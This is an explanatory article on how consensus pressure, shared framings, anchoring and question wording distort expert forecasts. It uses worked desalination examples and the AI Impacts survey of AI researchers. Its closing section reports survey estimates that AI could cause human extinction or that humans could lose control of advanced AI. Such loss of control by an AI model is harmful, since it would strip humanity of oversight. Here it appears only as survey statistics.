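# How consensus pressure and stock framings distort expert forecasts of emerging technologies

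## How expert panels are used to forecast new technologies

An expert panel is a group of people an organisation consults on questions whose answers it cannot look up. Governments, companies and research institutes use panels to estimate when a technology will arrive, what it will cost and what harm it may do. The formal methods were developed largely in American defence research and nuclear safety from the 1950s onward. They differ most in how much the panellists see of one another's answers, and in whether anyone later checks those answers against what happened.

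Panels are often used to forecast new technologies because ordinary forecasting tools have little data to draw on. A statistician can project next year's electricity demand from decades of records, but a device that nobody has yet sold has no records. A forecaster who names a date twenty-five years off may also have retired before anyone can check it, while ministries and firms have to commit money or write safety rules well before that date. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, defended panels on roughly these grounds. They argued that planners already relied on intuition to look ten to fifty years ahead, and might as well collect that intuition systematically from people who know the field. They conceded that such a study cannot predict unexpected breakthroughs and can only narrow down the dates of developments that can be extrapolated from the present.

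Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, are more selective about when to consult experts. They argue that experts add nothing where someone can measure the quantity or where good historical data exist, and cannot help where no relevant science exists. The ideal target is a quantity that one could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Colson and Cooke also repeat a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. That warning applies to part of any technology cost forecast, because costs depend on policy as well as engineering. An engineer knows a lot about how far a filter can improve, but perhaps no more than a newspaper reader about whether a government will subsidise the factory.

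The same question illustrates each procedure below: in what year will a plant first sell desalinated sea water for less than 20 US cents per cubic metre? The price and all the answers to this question are invented. Gordon and Helmer asked their panel on scientific breakthroughs a looser version, and the panel expected economically useful desalination sooner than any of the other thirty developments on its final list.

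### Four procedures

The Delphi survey is a questionnaire given in rounds, in which panellists don't learn who said what. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes a version with four rounds. In round one, each panellist privately writes down a year. Suppose seven people answer 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2038, 2046 and 2060. In round two, the organisers show the panel the median, or middle answer (2034), and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers (here 2030 to 2046). They ask everyone to reconsider and give reasons. In round three, they add a summary of the reasons for early and late dates and invite criticism of them. In round four, they pass on the counter-arguments and collect final answers, whose median becomes the group's forecast.

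Dalkey (1969) points out in *The Delphi Method* that the median of a panel's answers is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, so a planner who cannot tell the better experts from the worse loses nothing by choosing the median over the answer of a randomly picked expert.

The Delphi method came out of the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked chiefly for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer used five questionnaires, about a week apart, to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. According to Brown, the largest answer was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about 3 times the smallest in the last. The experiment was not made public until 1962. Gordon and Helmer then applied the method to long-range forecasting, with six panels and 82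 respondents, and by the end of the decade Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies had finished or were in progress. The method is still in ordinary use. *Delphi surveys*, by the German futures studies institute IZT, describes panels that answer anonymously online in at least two waves or, since 2017, in a real-time version.

In the variant of structured expert judgment with probability ranges that Colson and Cooke describe, known as the classical model, each expert gives three years: one with a 5 per cent chance that the event comes earlier, one with an even chance, and one with a 95 per cent chance. For the desalination question, someone might say 2029, 2036 and 2065. The organisers also include questions from the same field whose answers they know or soon will, and use these to test the expert's calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the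 events happen. For a well-calibrated expert, about one true value in ten should fall outside a 90 per cent range. If three out of ten fall outside, bad luck could still explain it, since the chance of three or more is 7 per cent. The chance of five or more is only 0.2 per cent, so with five it is sensible to conclude that the ranges were too narrow. The organisers then combine the answers by a formula, which in many studies gives more weight to the experts who did well on the test questions. Other protocols, such as IDEA, have experts discuss the question between two private estimates.

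Test questions are needed because experts often do poorly on them. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used such questions and found that only 87 of 320 experts, all established in their fields, scored above the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical accuracy, the formal version of the check just described. More than half scored below 0.5 per cent. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) later counted 49 such studies with 516 experts, but few other users of expert advice test the people they consult in this way.

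In a scenario workshop, participants discuss several stories about the future, written in advance by the organisers, rather than estimating a number. The Dutch public health institute RIVM says organisers usually list the forces that might shape the outcome, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and build contrasting stories around the ones that matter. For desalination, the forces might be energy prices and public funding, so one story could combine cheap power with generous subsidies and another expensive power with no subsidies. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation methods, describes a Danish form dating from 1993 in which experts present the scenarios to local citizens over two or three days. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* also includes policy-makers and business people among the participants. Participants criticise the stories, say what they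 would prefer, and work toward a plan of action. A coastal town might decide what to do about its water supply without forecasting when water will cost 20 cents.

Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, ask only questions that events will settle. The organisers would rewrite the sample question as "Will a plant sell desalinated water for less than 20 cents per cubic metre by 31 December 2030?" and state which published price would decide it. Participants enter a probability and can change it as often as they like until the deadline, and the organisers then score and rank everyone. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, a competition on geopolitical events run from the University of Pennsylvania, which Colson and Cooke mention as one of the few cases where anyone checked forecasters over several years. Scoring forecasts against events limits tournaments to short horizons, since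 organisers can't score a question about 2060 until 2060.

Tournaments brought two more terms into common use among forecasters. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20 per cent probability is odds of 1 to 4. Odds are useful for rare events because a move from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles them, while a move from 50 to 51 per cent hardly changes them. The Brier score measures the error of a person's probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions the person answered.

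A forecast of 20 per cent scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) The rule also rewards honest forecasts. A person who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Shading a forecast toward what colleagues think therefore worsens the score on average, unless the colleagues know something the forecaster doesn't. Delphi panellists face no such penalty, because usually nobody scores their forecasts.

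### Why panellists move toward the group

A panellist who forecast 2046 and then learns that the panel's median is 2034 may revise her answer for two different reasons. She may think the others have seen test results that she has not, or she may not want to be the odd one out. The social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard named these motives in their 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence is conforming to what others expect. The two often occur together, and a revised answer on a questionnaire looks the same whichever caused it.

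In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, in a group whose other members had agreed beforehand to give the same wrong answer. People judging such lines without pressure err less than 1 per cent of the time, but his 123 students sided with the wrong majority in 36.8 per cent of their choices.

Anonymity helps somewhat with this. Deutsch and Gerard repeated the experiment with students who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and read the others' supposed answers from a panel of lights. Over two series of judgments, errors in the direction of the group averaged 5.9 per person, compared with 7.1 face to face. The true benefit is probably larger, because some students had not understood that nobody could identify their answers. When the experimenters kept the partitions but offered theatre tickets to the groups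 with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.5, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of those fifteen students mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the other members. A panel that has agreed to produce a joint forecast is in a somewhat similar position.

Engineers forecasting the price of water in 2040 may be no less prone to conformity than students judging lines on a card. Deutsch and Gerard expected people to rely more on others the less sure they were of themselves, and their students did make more errors when they had to judge the lines from memory. Paying people for correct answers has had mixed results. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which payment lowered to 25. They also review a small earlier experiment in which payment reduced conformity on an easy task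 and increased it on a hard one. Forecasting new technologies is a hard task, and the increase makes sense if people copy their neighbours when they badly want to be right but can't tell what the right answer is.

RAND's researchers designed Delphi to counter this problem. Dalkey cites Asch and explains that questionnaires keep dominant personalities from steering the group, and that nobody has to agree because the process ends by taking a median. Yet the same researchers also wanted agreement. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe the method's purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. In the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer told the panel which items had reached a consensus and asked only those who disagreed to explain themselves. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*,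 likewise has the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range to defend or re-evaluate it.

Inviting panellists with outlying forecasts to explain them in writing can bring out information that the others lack. The panellist who answered 2060, for example, may know about a problem with brine disposal that the rest have overlooked. But the panellists who answered 2028 and 2060 must either write a justification or change their answers, while the one who answered 2034 can repeat the same answer without explanation. A busy expert may therefore shift without having learned anything. Consensus pressure is any feature of a procedure that, like this one, moves people toward the group's answer for reasons other than new evidence.

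Suppose all seven panellists move halfway to the median, purely to avoid an argument. Their answers become 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2036, 2040 and 2047. The median is still 2034, but the interquartile range has shrunk from sixteen years (2030 to 2046) to eight (2032 to 2040). A minister would reasonably take the narrower range as a sign that the experts are surer, and the experts may feel surer too, because more of their colleagues now agree with them. If cheap water then arrives in 2041, the median is seven years too early in either case, but only the original range contained the right answer. Real panels move less uniformly, and some of the movement comes from people learning from one another, which is why RAND went on to test the rounds against questions with known answers. Dalkey says of those tests that convergence would be less than desirable if it took the group away from the truth.

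Experts can also agree before they see each other's answers. Engineers and economists who follow energy technology know that the price of solar panels fell steeply as production grew. If the experts on a forecasting panel all rely on that story when asked about desalination, they will give similar dates, and each will feel that the others' answers confirm their own, although all of them are based on the same analogy. This is stock framing, the reuse of a familiar storyline or a ready-made set of scenarios in place of fresh reasoning about the case at hand. Scenario workshops are exposed to it by design, since participants start from stories that somebody else has written and must raise any omitted futures themselves. Stock framing is harder to see in a Delphi survey, where the first-round answers are already close together and the organisers report an early consensus. Anonymity does not prevent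 this, because the experts were not deferring to one another.

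## Why averaging fails when experts share their errors

Organisers average a panel's answers hoping that one expert's overestimate will cancel another's underestimate. Suppose five experts estimate what a cubic metre of desalinated water will cost in ten years. They answer 40, 50, 55, 65 and 80 US cents, and the price turns out to be 60. The mean answer is 58.

Each expert's error splits into two parts at the panel's mean. The expert who said 40 is 20 cents too low, because she is 18 below the mean and the mean is 2 below the truth. With *x* for one expert's answer, *m* for the mean and *T* for the truth, the split is

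*x* − *T* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*).

Now square both sides and average over the panel. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *T*), but it averages to zero, because the distances of a set of numbers from their own mean always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(*m* − *T*)² = average of (*x* − *T*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)².

The squared error of the panel's mean therefore equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Here the members' average squared error is 190, the variance is 186, and the panel's squared error is 4. The social scientist Scott Page popularized this result in 2007 as the diversity prediction theorem. Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that statisticians already knew it as the split of an estimator's error into bias and variance.

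The squared error of a panel's mean equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, so it can never exceed that average. But the mean can still do worse than most of the members. If four experts say 60 and a fifth says 160, the mean is 80, and if the true value is below 70, four of the five are closer to it than the mean. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports an experiment in which the group's estimate was worse than those of about 85 per cent of the individuals.

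A more varied panel is not necessarily more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for arguing that it is, since more variance usually brings more individual error. If the two outermost experts had said 30 and 90 instead of 40 and 80, the variance would be 386, the average squared error would be 390, and the panel would still be off by 2 cents. Variety helps when it puts people on both sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll called bracketing in 2006. *Forecasting* (2020) explains that averaging two estimates beats picking one at random if they bracket the truth, but does only as well as the average expert if they fall on the same side.

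The theorem also shows what happens when panellists revise their answers. In the table, the five experts move halfway to their mean in one case and halfway to the first speaker's answer of 40 in another.

| | Answers | Mean | Panel's squared error | Members' average squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 40, 50, 55, 65, 80 | 58 | 4 | 190 | 186 |
| Halfway to the mean | 49, 54, 56.5, 61.5, 69 | 58 | 4 | 50.5 | 46.5 |
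| Halfway to the first speaker | 40, 45, 47.5, 52.5, 60 | 49 | 121 | 167.5 | 46.5 |

When panel members move toward their mean, the panel looks much surer but its forecast doesn't change. When they move toward the first speaker's forecast instead, the panel looks just as sure, with the same variance of 46.5, but its forecast is 11 cents off instead of 2. Even so, the members' average squared error falls from 190 to 167.5. Experiments on this subject disagree largely because some researchers reported the panel's error and others reported the members'.

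### Errors that the whole panel has in common

Engineers who all reason from the fall in solar prices are likely to miss on the same side, and averaging keeps whatever error they have in common. To work out the cost, treat each expert's error as a common part, which everyone has because everyone reads the same projections, plus a private part. Let *s*² be the variance of one expert's error over many questions of this kind. Let *r* be the proportion of it that comes from the common part, which is also the correlation between any two experts' errors. The sum of *n* such errors has a variance of *ns*² from the experts taken singly and *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their mean:

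*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

If experts' errors have variance *s*² and each pair has correlation *r*, the average of *n* forecasts has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. When *r* is zero, this is *s*²/*n*, which keeps falling as the panel grows. When *r* is above zero, the variance can never fall below *rs*², however large the panel. The panel is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty experts are equivalent to 20/6.7, or about 3, independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to 3.3, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 3.33. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same limit to committees that judge candidates, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the effective number to work by Kish in 1965.

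Anyone who sees only a panel's answers will miss the errors its experts share. If a single expert typically misses the price by 10 cents, the mean of twenty independent experts would typically miss by 2.2 cents. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the mean typically misses by 5.8 cents. But someone who judged this second panel's reliability from the spread of its answers would expect a miss of only about 1.9 cents, because a shared error moves all the answers together and adds nothing to the spread. The organisers can detect shared errors only by using test questions to check whether the experts tend to miss in the same direction.

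### Information cascades

Experts who start with separate evidence can still end up sharing an error, even if none of them is timid or lazy. Economists described the mechanism, now called an information cascade, in two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

In a simple model, experts at a meeting say in turn whether a new desalination membrane will reach the market by 2035. Yes and no start out equally likely. Each expert has private evidence, perhaps a test in her own laboratory, that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. The first expert has nothing else to go on, so she reports what her evidence suggests. The second expert agrees with her if his evidence does. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and we assume he trusts his own.

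Now suppose both have said yes, and the third expert's evidence points to no. She can infer two pieces of evidence for yes and has one against, which leaves a 70 per cent chance that yes is right. So she says yes. She would also have said yes if her own evidence had agreed, so the others learn nothing from her answer. The fourth expert and everyone after are in the same position as the third, and twenty experts can all say yes on the evidence of the first two.

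A cascade starts as soon as one answer leads by two, and the chance that it starts on the wrong one is 0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16 per cent. Adding speakers does not lower that figure. Paying them for accuracy would not lower it either, because each of them is already giving the answer most likely to be right. If 21 experts instead wrote down what their own evidence suggested, the majority would be wrong 2.6 per cent of the time.

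Real people are less consistent than this, but something similar shows up in experiments. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, modelled people who partly use their own judgment and partly follow the majority. When influence was strong, simulated groups of 100 ended up either mostly right or mostly wrong, with little in between. They then reanalysed four experiments with factual two-option questions, in three of which people answered in sequence. Looking only at questions that 40 to 60 per cent of people got right alone, they found the same split in some of the data. One of those experiments, by Frey and van de Rijt, had found that influence made individuals more likely to be right but majorities less likely to be right.

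Cascades may also make people who decide late less accurate. *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (Bate, Pilgrim and Mann, 2026) models people who decide once they feel confident enough, and each decision can set off a wave of others. In the model, seeing others decide made people faster and more accurate on average, but those still undecided after the waves were systematically biased and made less accurate decisions later, more so in larger groups.

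### Experiments with numerical feedback

A Delphi survey has no speaking order, but its feedback still shows people what the group thinks. Later sections cover tests of the full procedure, while several laboratory experiments have isolated the effect of seeing other people's numbers.

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. For two questions they saw nothing between rounds, for two they saw the group's mean, and for two they saw everybody's earlier estimates. Estimates within 10 per cent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and those up to 40 per cent away earned less, so nobody had a financial reason to agree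 with the others.

Students' estimates converged strongly when they saw one another's numbers and hardly at all when they did not. The groups' collective error did not fall significantly, and the true answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. The experimenters scored its position from 6, if it lay between the two middle answers of the twelve, to 0, if it lay outside all of them, and feedback lowered the score by about one. Students who saw others' estimates also became more confident than those who did not.

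Despite the title, the groups' central estimates did not get worse, and error fell slightly where students saw the mean. This resembles the second row of the table, in which everyone moves toward a mean that stays about where it was. Becker adds that if variance falls and the group's error does not rise, the theorem implies that the average member has improved. Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the same data found this improvement. The harm in the Zurich experiment is to whoever commissions the estimate and, like the minister in the earlier Delphi example, mistakes a narrower range for better knowledge.

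Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that people could not learn enough from seeing others' estimates alone. They had students in Philadelphia discuss each of 16 questions for 90 seconds in online chat groups of 8 to 10. Individuals' second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any. The spread of estimates also narrowed on more than 80 per cent of questions. These results concern individual accuracy, which usually rises when people converge, so on their own they do not contradict the Zurich result.

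Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger experiment, published in 2017 and included as a chapter in Becker's dissertation. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a photographed meal or the number of sweets in a jar, answering each question three times. Thirteen groups of 40 had an equal network, in which everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their average answer. Another 13 groups of 40 had a centralised network, in which one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The other 320 people revised their answers alone.

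In the equal networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43 per cent and the average individual's error by 23 per cent. The group's error also fell, by 10 per cent for the mean and 12 per cent for the median. People who revised alone improved by only 3 per cent, and their groups' means and medians did not change significantly. The equal networks did better because accurate people changed their answers less while others moved toward them, which brought the group's average closer to the truth. The size of a person's revision correlated with their initial error at 0.41, and at 0.25 after the researchers allowed for how far each person had started from the neighbours' average.

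In the centralised networks, the group followed the person in the middle. The group's later movement correlated at 0.92 with the gap between that person's first answer and the group's. Across all questions, the group's accuracy did not change reliably. When the central person's answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the mean's error fell by 43 per cent, and when it was on the other side, the error rose by 19 per cent. An inaccurate central answer could still help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central answer of 120 pulls the group the right way.

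Letting panels exchange numbers freely may not improve their average forecast, even when nobody dominates. A second experiment in Becker's dissertation used financial forecasts, a task closer to what expert panels do. The groups converged on their original mean, so individual forecasts improved but the group average did not. Becker allows that any improvement in the group average may have been too small to detect amid the noise of financial forecasting.

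### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about who has influence. In the Zurich groups everyone saw the same information, so the only way to gain influence was to refuse to change one's answer. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) shows that whether a group's error shrinks or grows depends on which members are influential. The group usually improves if they are the accurate ones, though it can overshoot by relying on them too much, and it gets worse if their answers were already close to the average. In an ordinary meeting, influence also goes to talkative or persuasive people, who may not be the accurate ones. Becker also argues that the Zurich groups, at twelve people each, were too small to reveal an improvement of the size found with groups of forty.

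Averaging can also fail when the first estimates are skewed. Estimates of quantities that cannot go below zero usually include a few very high answers, which pull up the mean. The Zurich students' mean estimate of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, while their median was 130 and the true figure was 184. A group that moves toward such a mean is following a few wild guesses, and one person picked at random would probably have been closer to the true figure.

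Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, turned this into a model. They write the group's final estimate as

*ω* × (the central person's first answer) + (1 − *ω*) × (the mean of all first answers),

where *ω* runs from 0, when everyone has an equal say, to 1, when one person dictates the result. The panel that moved halfway to its first speaker had an *ω* of one half, so its mean became half of 40 plus half of 58, or 49. In the model, a central person tends to help when the first estimates have a heavy upper tail or run too high. Equal influence tends to be better when the estimates lie close together and run too low.

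They tested the model on four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants, 54 tasks and 687 group estimates. For each task they measured whether a long-tailed or a symmetrical curve fitted the first answers better. Error was lower with more centralised influence where the long-tailed curve fitted better, and with more equal influence where the symmetrical curve did. The test assumes that any interaction makes influence less equal than it was before anyone communicated. It also uses the mean as the group's estimate, but a panel can take the median instead, which limits the effect of extreme answers without appointing a leader. The finding still matters for technology forecasts, because dates and costs have a lower limit but no upper one, and an organiser who feeds back the mean date may pull a whole panel toward one very late answer.

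*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model in which social influence generally helps groups whose average starts far from the truth and harms those whose average starts close to it. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of group a forecasting panel is.

Finally, the studies measure accuracy in different ways. Applying the theorem before and after discussion shows that the change in the members' average squared error equals the change in the group's squared error plus the change in variance. Pilgrim and Becker checked this against 2,236 trials from six published datasets. Variance fell in 90 per cent of the trials, and in all of those the members improved more than the group or got worse by less. Individuals who revised their estimates after exchanging numbers in equal networks, or after open discussion, were likely to improve even where their group's estimate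 got worse. The most accurate quarter of people benefited about as much as the rest.

Gürçay and colleagues measured individuals, while the main result in Zurich concerned the group, so both can be right. The individual measure matters for a firm whose engineers discuss a forecast and then each plan a separate project. A government that publishes one date from a panel needs the group measure, and the gains that Pilgrim and Becker describe may not help it.

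Most of these experiments used questions on which people's guesses scatter. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (Girard, Pavlov and Wilson, 2016) included questions with a wrong answer that many people find obvious, which is closer to the situation of experts who share a storyline. In the experiment, 52 students answered five multiple-choice questions, ten rounds each, with anonymous feedback on how others had answered. A correct answer earned 10 tokens and "I am not sure" earned 6, which gave students a reason to admit they did not know. A group's final performance depended heavily on how many of its members had confidently chosen the wrong answer in the first round. About half of the students who were unsure at first had the right answer by the last round, compared with about a quarter of those who began with the wrong one.

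## How question wording and starting numbers shape an estimate

Panellists who share no storyline can still make the same error because they all read the same questionnaire. Its wording, units or any numbers in it may shift all their answers in the same direction. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the simplest case, the effect of a number unrelated to the question.

### The pull of a starting number

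Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number or option seen beforehand. In a classic experiment described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, so a 55-point difference in the starting number moved the median by 20 points, or 36 per cent of that difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In 2014 the Many Labs project put a later set of anchoring questions to 36 groups of participants and again found a strong effect.

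Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have seen, adjust it toward a plausible answer and stop too soon. In 1997 Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective recall instead. To decide whether the figure might be 65 per cent, people think of facts that would fit 65 per cent, such as how many countries Africa has, and those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate. Experiments by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich suggest that both happen. Adjustment seems to matter most when people come up with a starting number themselves and know it is wrong, as when they work out the year of George Washington's first election by counting forward from 1776. Selective recall fits better when the number comes from someone else, as in a questionnaire.

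The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people stop adjusting too soon, more effort should help. But if they recall a one-sided set of facts, more effort may only bring up more facts of the same kind, and asking why the number might be wrong should work better. When Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried this in 2000 with car dealers and mechanics who were valuing a used car, the anchor had less effect on the estimates.

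Starting numbers influence professionals too. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house for sale and read a booklet that gave either a high or a low asking price. The agents' valuations moved by 41 per cent of the difference between the two prices, compared with 48 per cent for business students with no experience of selling houses. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, but the agents denied it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that people who knew more about a subject were less susceptible to the effect, though warning people about it did little. This is only mildly reassuring for technology forecasts, because a membrane engineer knows a great deal about membranes but, like everyone else, little about the date being forecast.

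Suppose the organisers of the desalination panel had first asked whether cheap water would arrive before or after 2050, a year they had picked arbitrarily, and every answer had then moved 36 per cent of the way to 2050. The median would shift from 2034 to 2040, and the interquartile range would shrink from sixteen years to about ten.

### A year or a probability

Real questionnaires rarely contain a number as arbitrary as the one on the wheel, but organisers must choose a format, which can have a similar effect. The best evidence of this among experts comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveys people who publish at leading artificial intelligence conferences. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 of them, offered payment, and received answers from 2,778, or 15 per cent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*,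 published in a journal in 2025. They randomly assigned respondents different wordings of the same question, so the survey is also an experiment on wording.

Every question about timing came in two formats. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and, for each, said how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and, for each, gave the probability that the event would have happened by then. Someone with a settled opinion would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

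Forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, varied with the question format. Respondents who were asked for years gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the same chance at 34 years. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

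*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the raw answers. The table gives the median answer to each question. "Tasks" means machine intelligence as just defined, and "occupations" means the point at which machines could do every job.

| | Respondents who supplied the years | Respondents who supplied the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% by 10 years, 30% by 20, 50% by 40 |
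| Occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% by 10 years, 2% by 20, 10% by 50 |

The two formats come closest for occupations at the 10 per cent level, where the median answers are 40 and 50 years. Their answers also differ widely on narrower questions. In Adamczewski's analysis of the forecasts for shop assistants, the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave automation a 50 per cent chance by 2043, while about 85 per cent of those who supplied years put the 50 per cent chance in 2043 or earlier.

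One likely cause is that asking for a year implies that the event will happen. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do every job can answer 0 per cent when asked for the chance within each period. Asked when the chance will reach 90 per cent, the same person has to name a year and can express the doubt only by naming an absurd one. A few people evidently did this, since the mean answer for a 50 per cent chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years. Others probably gave a date they did not fully believe.

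The headline estimate, a 50 per cent chance by 2047, combines both formats. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average crossed 50 per cent. Using only one format would have given about 2040 or 2057, depending on the format. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop since the 2022 survey, which was the change that drew the most attention when the results came out. The drop is fairly reliable, though. It showed up clearly among people given the same format in both years, and even the format that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the two formats combined had given in 2022. An organiser who keeps the wording fixed can therefore learn something from changes in the answers, but will have little idea whether the dates themselves are right.

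The size of the survey does not correct any error that the question wording has introduced into all the answers. The published graphs show a narrow band around the average answer, but the band does not include that error.

### Every task or every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 wave and 104 years in the 2022 wave.

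The order of the two dates is stranger than the gap between them. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, survey leader Katja Grace meant "task" to include whole occupations, so the date for tasks should be the same as the date for occupations or later. Respondents put it two generations earlier.

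Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, and they are careful not to attribute it to wording alone, since the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the respondents who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Selective recall would predict a late answer after that exercise, because a person who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will easily remember reasons for delay. Respondents asked about "every task" were not prompted to picture a particular worker. This explanation is a guess, but organisers could easily test it by dropping the preliminary questions for half of the panel.

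A third method gave a result close to the date for tasks. The researchers asked people how far their own branch of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years. The method covers one field at a time and ignores any acceleration, so the result is far from conclusive.

Most readers never learn that there were two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates and the rest gave neither. Adamczewski proposes combining the answers to both questions into a single curve, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048, a 50 per cent chance by 2073 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This stops people from choosing the date that suits them, but it gives the two wordings equal weight, and nothing in the survey shows that the truth lies between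 them. Adamczewski grants that a purist might call expert opinion on this question unstable rather than divided.

AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when Katja Grace published the organization's *FAQ* about the survey's methods in October 2025. The 2023 figures therefore remain the ones to use.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

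Changes of wording mattered much less when the same researchers were asked about catastrophe. Each respondent gave the probability of one of three events:

- future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
- human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome;
- future AI advances cause that outcome within the next 100 years.

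The median was 10 per cent for the version about losing control and 5 per cent for the other two. The gap is this large because people like round numbers. Many respondents wrote exactly 5 or exactly 10, so the median jumps from one to the other once more than half of them answer 10 per cent or more. That share was 47 per cent for the general version, 51 per cent for losing control and 41 per cent for the version with a time limit. The difference of four percentage points between the general version, with 1,321 people, and the version about losing control, with 661, could well be chance.

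Even so, the version about losing control should have produced a lower estimate. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI might destroy or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Tversky and Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a general one that includes it. This may have happened here, on a small scale.

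Every respondent also divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5 per cent. Some changes of wording had no effect. On a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI systems, and answered no differently from the rest.

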